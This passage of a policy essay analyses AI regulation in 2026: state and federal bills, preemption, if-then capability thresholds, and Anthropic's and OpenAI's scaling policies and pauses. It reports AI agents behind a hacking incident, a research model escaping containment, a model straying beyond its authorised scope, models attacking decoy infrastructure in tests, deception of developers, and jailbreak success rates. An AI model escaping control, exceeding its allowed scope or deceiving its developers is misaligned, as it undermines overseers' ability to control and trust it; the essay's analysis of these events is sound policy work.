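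Winter and Bullock's claim that rules are hard to undo has exceptions. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By then the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Legislators in both places relaxed a rule within a few years of passing it, which makes early regulation less risky than Winter and Bullock suggest, at least where well-organised opponents are ready to press for repeal.

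### Who decides when to act

Building government capacity now gives governments the option to regulate AI strictly later, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is when to do so. In a shorter statement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate strictly. One reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

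An official who wants to delay rules can always say that next month's evidence will be better. Companies that oppose strict rules can support more research and testing as a way to delay them. Even good information doesn't guarantee action. Staff at OpenAI had warnings about their agents weeks before the Hugging Face hack, but the tests continued.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. They don't specify what evidence would show this, but they suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a stated condition occurs and would settle part of the question in advance.

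Some people have the opposite worry, that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that powers to collect reports or test models are hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. In their view, the US government was already misusing such powers to punish Anthropic for positions it took while negotiating a contract with the Department of War.

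That caution is reasonable, but officials might learn that a model was days away from causing a catastrophe and have no lawful way to stop it. To have a real choice, a government needs some authority to act as well as the knowledge to use it wisely.

### A worked decision

An example with invented numbers illustrates when building capacity is the better choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will need strict rules. Society loses 10 units, mostly through lost innovation, if it adopts strict rules it doesn't need, and 100 units if it lacks them when it does. Building capacity takes 1 unit and gives the government an 80% chance of acting in time if strict rules are needed. A government that waits without building capacity always acts too late.

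| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rules now** | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| **Wait** | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| **Build capacity and decide later** | 1 + (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) | 5 |

A government that builds capacity loses 1 whatever happens. It also has a 4% chance (20% of 20%) of needing strict rules and adopting them too late, which adds an expected loss of 4.

Building capacity is better than waiting even for someone who thinks the danger is slight. With the same costs and the same 80% chance of acting in time, it is worthwhile if the chance of needing strict rules is above 1.25%.

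The comparison with strict rules now is much closer. If *a* is the chance of acting in time, the expected loss from building capacity is:

1 + 20(1 − *a*)

This equals 8 when *a*, the chance of acting in time, is 65%, so strict rules now are better if *a* is lower than that. They are also better if *a* stays at 80% but the chance of needing them exceeds 30%.

The chance of acting in time depends partly on whether somebody decides to act. If an agency has a 90% chance of being ready and politicians have a 70% chance of following its advice, the chance of acting in time is 63%, just under the break-even point. An excellent agency can therefore be a poor substitute for rules if politicians are likely to hesitate.

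Lead times matter in the same way. If an agency needs two years to become useful, and there is an even chance that it will be needed before then, *a* cannot exceed 50% and the expected loss is at least 11. This is a difficulty for Winter and Bullock, because longer lead times make it more urgent to start building institutions but less safe to rely on them alone. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and thinks a capable agency would take three years to build, should lean towards rules now.

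The table also favors early rules, because its figures are for rules that work perfectly. If early rules failed in a fifth of the cases where they were needed, their expected loss would rise from 8 to 12. But if legislators could repeal needless rules quickly, so that the loss from those rules was 4 instead of 10, the expected loss would fall to 3.2 and early rules would be better than building capacity. The better option can therefore depend on how hard rules are to undo, which is disputed.

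Governments can also combine the choices. A duty to report incidents binds companies now and gives officials practice in reading the reports.

### Anthropic's case for acting in June 2026

Anthropic had supported state laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, but in June 2026 it announced that disclosure was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and legal authority for the government to block or deter dangerous releases. The document's main evidence of rapid progress is that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

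Winter and Bullock had cited the same model in April as a reason to protect whistleblowers, so people who agreed about what the model could do still disagreed about how far the law should go. Better evidence may narrow such disagreements, but in this case it didn't settle when to act.

Anthropic's full framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. At least every six months, they would publish an assessment of the overall risk from their models, including substantially riskier ones that they use only internally.

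Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted assessment, work with the company's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the assessment's conclusions. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. The evaluator would test the company's judgement of risk, whereas an Illinois auditor needs to check only whether the company followed its own framework.

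Anthropic's definition of an incident is close to the one in the state laws, except that the theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack a month later might not have met either definition.

The framework is less definite about blocking a model. It suggests that an agency could seek fines or restrictions in four situations:

- the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
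- the evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

One optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would prevent a hostile official from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also leave an expert agency powerless if it noticed a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed. Another option would require the agency to go to court, with a faster route for imminent catastrophes.

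Anthropic says governments could begin with a lighter version and strengthen it as models improve and evaluators gain experience. It wants a commitment to testing now but leaves room to decide later how strong the blocking power should be. The second half of its framework is close to Winter and Bullock's approach. There, Anthropic recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which it says "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis".

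Anthropic is an interested party, since the rules it proposes would also bind its main rivals and stop them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. The company also gives no measurement that would have shown whether the time to act had come. Within five months, its chief executive, Amodei, extended the proposed blocking power to training and internal use in his November principles.

### The federal bill and the override of state law

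A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Winter and Bullock think the federal government should eventually regulate frontier AI and replace state rules that duplicate its own. But they object to preempting state laws before federal rules are in place, because Congress might then fail to pass any, leaving nobody to regulate frontier AI, and the preemption would be hard to repeal.

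Congress came close to that position in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock say that the federal government had never overridden state laws on an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate that technology.

The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without a new statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband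 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A group of 203 state legislators objected to the override. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

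#### What the FRONTIER Act would create

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license independent verifiers. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over three years, would have to retain a verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, and would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

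The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

Much of this fits radical optionality. The bill would set up an expert office before an emergency. It would also go further than Winter and Bullock by giving the government an emergency power. The time limits reduce the danger that a mistaken order becomes permanent.

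Other provisions would narrow later choices. The emergency order would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better methods allowed a developer to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary might be unable to extend coverage to that developer.

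The override has caused the most argument. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If a state discovered in 2028 that its auditors needed to inspect training runs, it could not simply require developers to allow it.

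States can act as a backup when the federal government is slow. In the worked example, if states acted in time in a quarter of the cases where the federal government failed to, the expected loss from building capacity would fall from 5 to 4. An override that removed this backup would be worthwhile only if uniform rules saved more than this difference of 1.

#### The argument for one set of rules

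Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants companies to have one standard across all fifty states. He argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA estimates that overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, calculated on the association's own assumptions.

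The burden on frontier developers looks much smaller, since one safety framework could probably satisfy all three state laws. Schruers has a stronger case if many more states pass laws that require different tests and reports.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise in which federal rules would be a floor, overriding only state laws that were less protective. This would keep states available as a backup, though courts might struggle to decide which of two laws was more protective. For example, a state might give companies 15 days to report every escape from a test environment, while federal law gave them three days but covered only escapes that caused injury.

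### What the new Congress can do

By 2 December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is also adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

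Senators have made less visible progress. In September John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and override state laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies (ARI (2026)). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

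The Democrats' victory in November changed who will lead the negotiations. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, was not involved in Thune's bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan for federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, and independent audits. She has not yet decided how to enforce them.

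Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate on a bill. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. A moderate bill might attract that many, but winning them over to a strict one would be much harder while President Trump opposes binding regulation.

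Capacity is easier to build under these conditions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests putting money for CAISI into legislation that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congressional committees can also question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, which requires no new law. Wiblin wants experts to draft strong legislation now, so that Congress has a carefully written bill ready if another AI incident suddenly makes it willing to act.

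Drafting legislation in advance takes little effort and could save months. But it relies on a warning event that is serious enough to change votes and mild enough for the country to recover from. Wiblin also expects an angry public to favour simple, sweeping measures after such an event, so legislators might ignore the careful draft.

The bills waiting for the new Congress include both approaches. According to Crowell & Moring, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use after certain catastrophic incidents. This would create the capacity for a shutdown without committing anyone in advance to use it. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until several federal safeguards exist. That bill would commit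 the government to a rule before such a model appeared.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion held on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one either. If they are right, state laws will remain the main binding American rules on frontier developers throughout 2027, and overriding those laws without a federal replacement would remove these rules.

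## Tying stricter safeguards to measured capability

Khanna's planned bill would prohibit a kind of model that nobody has built yet, so officials would need a test to determine when one exists. AI companies have faced the same problem since 2023. Several use if-then commitments, which require risk mitigations Y to be in place if an AI model has capability X (Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 2024). The fuller version in Karnofsky (2024) adds a promise to delay deployment if the mitigations aren't ready.

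Such a commitment has four parts. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons is a typical case:

- **Dangerous capability:** helping people with only basic technical training to make a known biological weapon
- **Threshold:** the help is "meaningful" compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021
- **Test:** questions written by experts, covering five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent
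- **Response:** tighter security and safeguards against misuse, without which OpenAI does not release the model

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on dates

Suppose one minister expects AI to take over AI research completely in 2027 and another expects it in 2040. They will disagree about whether to restrict AI companies this year, but both could accept a law that makes companies test for this ability every three months and stop if they find it. The law would already be in place if the ability appeared in 2027, though if it didn't appear until 2040, companies would have spent years paying for tests that found nothing and for safeguards they didn't yet need.

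The idea also appeals to people who want policy to wait for evidence. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* compares if-then commitments to several prominent researchers' proposal for a blueprint that maps possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Winter and Bullock's if-then rules are a version of this approach.

MIRI's researchers, however, doubt that anyone will soon have adequate safeguards for superintelligence, so they would accept only a commitment that leads to a halt in development. The two ministers will also disagree again when someone has to choose the threshold, because it must leave enough time to react.

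### How large a margin the threshold needs

Suppose a developer tests its models every *E* months and needs *L* months to put a safeguard in place once a test shows that it is due. Capability doubles every *D* months. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out *E* months later, and the safeguard is ready *L* months after that. In the meantime capability has grown by this factor:

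growth = 2^((*E* + *L*)/*D*)

The threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level by at least the factor by which capability can grow before the safeguard is ready. If tests run every three months and the safeguard takes five months to prepare, capability can grow for up to eight months after crossing the threshold. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2^(8/4) = 4, so the threshold should be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every seven months, the factor is 2^(8/7), or about 2.2.

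The calculation needs a unit of capability, and the best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Factor if development continues | Threshold | Factor if the developer pauses | Threshold |
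|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 months** | 2.2 | 18 hours | 1.3 | 30 hours |
| **4 months** | 4 | 10 hours | 1.7 | 24 hours |
| **3 months** | 6.3 | 6 hours | 2 | 20 hours |

These doubling times are close to published estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later estimated a little over four months, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. So the minister who expects rapid progress will want a threshold of 10 hours or less, while the other may accept 18 hours. Their disagreement is now about how fast capability is growing, and recent measurements can partly settle it.

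The last two columns show how a promise to pause affects the threshold. If the developer stops building more capable models as soon as one tests above the threshold, capability does not grow during the *L* months, and the margin only has to cover the time between tests. A developer that withdraws such a promise should lower its thresholds to compensate, from 24 hours to 10 with a four-month doubling time.

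Preparing the safeguard in advance also helps. Cutting *L* from five months to one reduces the factor from 4 to 2, even if development never stops.

The margin should be larger still if tests understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single test result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If the true horizon could be 1.5 times the measured one, the factor of 4 becomes 6.

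All of this assumes steady growth, which is doubtful. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's main measure of training progress improved much faster in 2026 than before, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a surge of further advances could come as soon as 2027. If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after a model passed the 10-hour threshold, capability would reach 40 hours in four months. The safeguard takes up to eight, so the developer could have a dangerous model without a safeguard for four months. A single large training run could also produce a jump in capability between two tests, which the developer could catch only by testing the model during training.

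### Anthropic's policy, from a pledge to pause to a roadmap

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability to the safeguards they required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect in May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

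On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company also gave up the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

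Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section from the company's own plans. The main documents under the policy are now a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with rules for redactions and outside review.

This has some merit, because a detailed report on a model's risks gives outsiders more to criticise than an announcement of whether it has reached a given level. The old pledge may also have been hard to believe, because a company that thinks its rivals are less careful has a strong reason not to let them overtake it.

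But a condition about leads doesn't require either company to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, because neither has a significant lead. If every frontier developer adopted the condition, only a company far ahead of the rest would ever have to pause. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did in November 2026 when it postponed a training run. An incident was not among the reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's management made that decision, and different managers could have decided otherwise.

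### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for three kinds of capability, with two levels for each. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures are far higher than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the American state laws.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
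| **Biological and chemical** | Gives novices meaningful help to make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological agent without human intervention |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
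| **AI self-improvement** | Is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

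OpenAI runs automated tests with scores chosen in advance as warning signs, and can follow them with longer work by experts. No test score triggers these rules automatically. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

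OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every agentic use of the model.

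OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical capability level. For instance, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

Two of its tests bear on that claim. One used decoys based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the other, people's attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help failed 91.5% of the time with Astra and 59% with Sol. The first result is impressive, but OpenAI built the test, and Astra may behave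 differently when the opportunity to attack is less familiar. In the second test, Astra alone failed to stop about one attempt in twelve, which is why OpenAI added filters and restricted access to Astra's most advanced abilities.

OpenAI's rule never forced a complete halt, because OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical in the same announcement in which it found the safeguards good enough. Between the two announcements, it held some work back and continued smaller training runs under tighter controls. That was a sensible response to an uncertain result. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model needed when it already had a model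 that was probably Critical and that it wanted to sell.

In practice, a Critical rating has led to restricted release rather than a halt in development. On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Giving defenders such a tool first may well make software safer.

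### What caused OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and October 2026. The last column gives the most likely main reason.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Incident |
| **Two weeks, reported on 18 August** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Incident, with the evidence about Astra as a second reason |
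| **From 7 August** | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Threshold |
| **Until 28 August** | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Both |
| **20 September to 1 October** | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Incident |
| **Late September** | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |

The August pauses are the hardest to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face hack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and Axios notes that the company insisted it was not simply reacting to the hack. Yet OpenAI shut down the riskiest runs immediately after the hack, before it had the test results on Astra. In its September account, it places the two-week pause after the incident and does not mention the threshold. The threshold most clearly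 affected Astra itself. OpenAI made the model meet the strictest security standard, and on 18 August engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to safer systems.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the September training pause to a research model's escape on the 20th. OpenAI later disclosed that the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* counts it as the second pause in three months, and both followed an incident.

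OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Neither a capability threshold nor an incident prompted the decision. The tests measured how the model behaved, while a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of pacing, and said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

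So incidents caused both pauses in training, and the Critical threshold mostly determined how carefully OpenAI handled one model. Thresholds are still useful, since without one OpenAI might have treated Astra like its predecessors. But OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face hack, as High, so a rule that applies only at the Critical level could not have prevented that attack. The framework did call for safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI used High models internally on a large scale. However, a company deciding whether 1,200 agents in an evaluation count as internal use will tend to decide in its own favour.

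One remedy is to add triggers based on conduct, such as "if an agent reaches an outside machine without permission, stop all similar runs". The Insider describes an OpenAI system for this, Control Room, which lets staff or an automated monitor stop any research task within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models stop answering until it works again. Repairing whatever went wrong may still take months.

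### Tests that reach their ceiling

To estimate a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The method works well while the model fails at a good share of the longer tasks. Once it completes nearly all of them, very different values of *h* fit the data almost equally well.

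In January 2026, METR estimated the task-completion time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the results, and a correction in March lowered those for recent models by up to 20%.

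With a seven-month doubling time, the threshold in the earlier example is 18 hours, which METR's tasks cannot reliably measure. With a four-month doubling time, it is 10 hours, which is within their range. If the safety margin is fourfold, tasks that measure reliably up to 16 hours can warn of dangers that arise at up to 64 hours. Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are expensive to make. To calibrate a task that takes a person two weeks, METR would have to pay someone to spend two weeks on it, and several people to learn how much completion times vary.

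OpenAI had the same difficulty with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws in the V8 browser engine that had become public more recently. That test is small, so each flaw is worth five percentage points. OpenAI also based the Critical rating on experts' observations of what the model could do to real, well-defended software.

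#### A measure with more room

Pachocki's answer, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is to measure the model at an earlier stage. Before a developer trains a model to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains it to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in a huge collection of writing. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

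log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

*N* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value is better. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean), and GPT-4 about 40%.

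Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity value that none of them will pass until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. One advantage of this measure over a set of tasks is that scores still have room to improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who is not sure it is the right basis for pacing, but thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

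Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies use different datasets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. Most seriously, chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stop just short of the agreed limit and keep making its models more dangerous through later training.

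No one knows which value is dangerous, either. OpenAI saw major advances in hacking and mathematics once its models went below 0.8, but Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that they would appear there. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot say what they will be. A limit at 0.70 might be prudent, but it would be a guess about where the danger begins. A hacking test, by contrast, is closely tied to a danger but soon stops distinguishing between models.

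### Thresholds that their authors can move

Companies can revise the thresholds they set for themselves. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, about one every five weeks. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved models' ability to copy themselves and resist shutdown into a category for further research, with no threshold.

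Companies are often right to revise their thresholds, and if they could never correct a bad one, they would be wise not to set any. OpenAI, for example, argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that the threat from self-copying was not yet understood well enough to measure. But outsiders cannot tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or backs away from a commitment when the same people write the rule, run the test and want to release the product.

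*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what people would have promised in 2020. They might well have agreed to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive their developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done or nearly done both, and no pause followed. The essay therefore calls on companies to pause now and work out what safeguards are needed. Hindsight makes this argument easier than it should be. "Appears to deceive" is a loose trigger, and a model that lies in a contrived test may be harmless. Still, it is fair to ask why a warning sign should count for less after it appears than it did before.

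Legislation could slow changes to thresholds. For example, a law might let a company change a threshold only for models it has not begun to train, so that it could not raise the threshold for a model that was about to reach it. The existing state laws contain no such limit, and they do not cover some of the promises companies make. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those duties.

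### Exceptions for competitors

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It has to rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions prevent companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards to below each other's level. But they still allow the least careful company to lower the standard for the others. If safeguards could be scored out of ten and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards scored at two, OpenAI could lower its own from eight to three and still meet the last condition.

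The test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because it gets easier to pass as the existing risk grows. Suppose five companies each have a model that independently carries a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds less than two percentage points to the existing risk. But the yearly chance that at least one of the models causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

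Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, praises such clauses for at least stating publicly how one company would respond to another. He observes, however, that they relax commitments and do nothing to reduce the harm. A company could also write a clause promising to tighten its safeguards if a rival did.

### Companies that act alone

A company that pauses loses money and time, while everybody benefits from the safety the pause produces. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in making this complaint, but it is plausible. Earlier that month, Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies and that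 agreement might be difficult to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Mengesha points to climate policy experiments that suggest why. Players contribute to a common fund, and everyone suffers a disaster if the total falls short of a threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. AI developers are in much the same position, since they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and don't know what their rivals would do if they found one. A game with small stakes is a limited guide to how companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would behave, but those companies have more to lose by stopping alone than the players do by contributing.

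He proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. Existing company policies have no explicit trigger for that case. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file what they would do, what would trigger it and how much money and staff they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. It could also require a bond, which a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

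Mengesha's view that openness might considerably improve coordination even without legal force looks optimistic after the events of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their thresholds, yet Anthropic withdrew its pledge and OpenAI paused in September without knowing what its rivals would do. The bond is more promising because it would make it expensive for a company to break its own commitment. But it would need a public body with the power to decide when a trigger had been reached, and a company that could lose its deposit would have a strong incentive to dispute the test result.

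## Dividing effort, and how published programmes combine the two

A company that has posted a bond knows when it must act and what it will lose if it doesn't, but it still has to decide each year how many researchers should improve safeguards for today's systems and how many should work on methods for far more advanced ones. The right split depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive, which nobody knows.

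### When work is worth most

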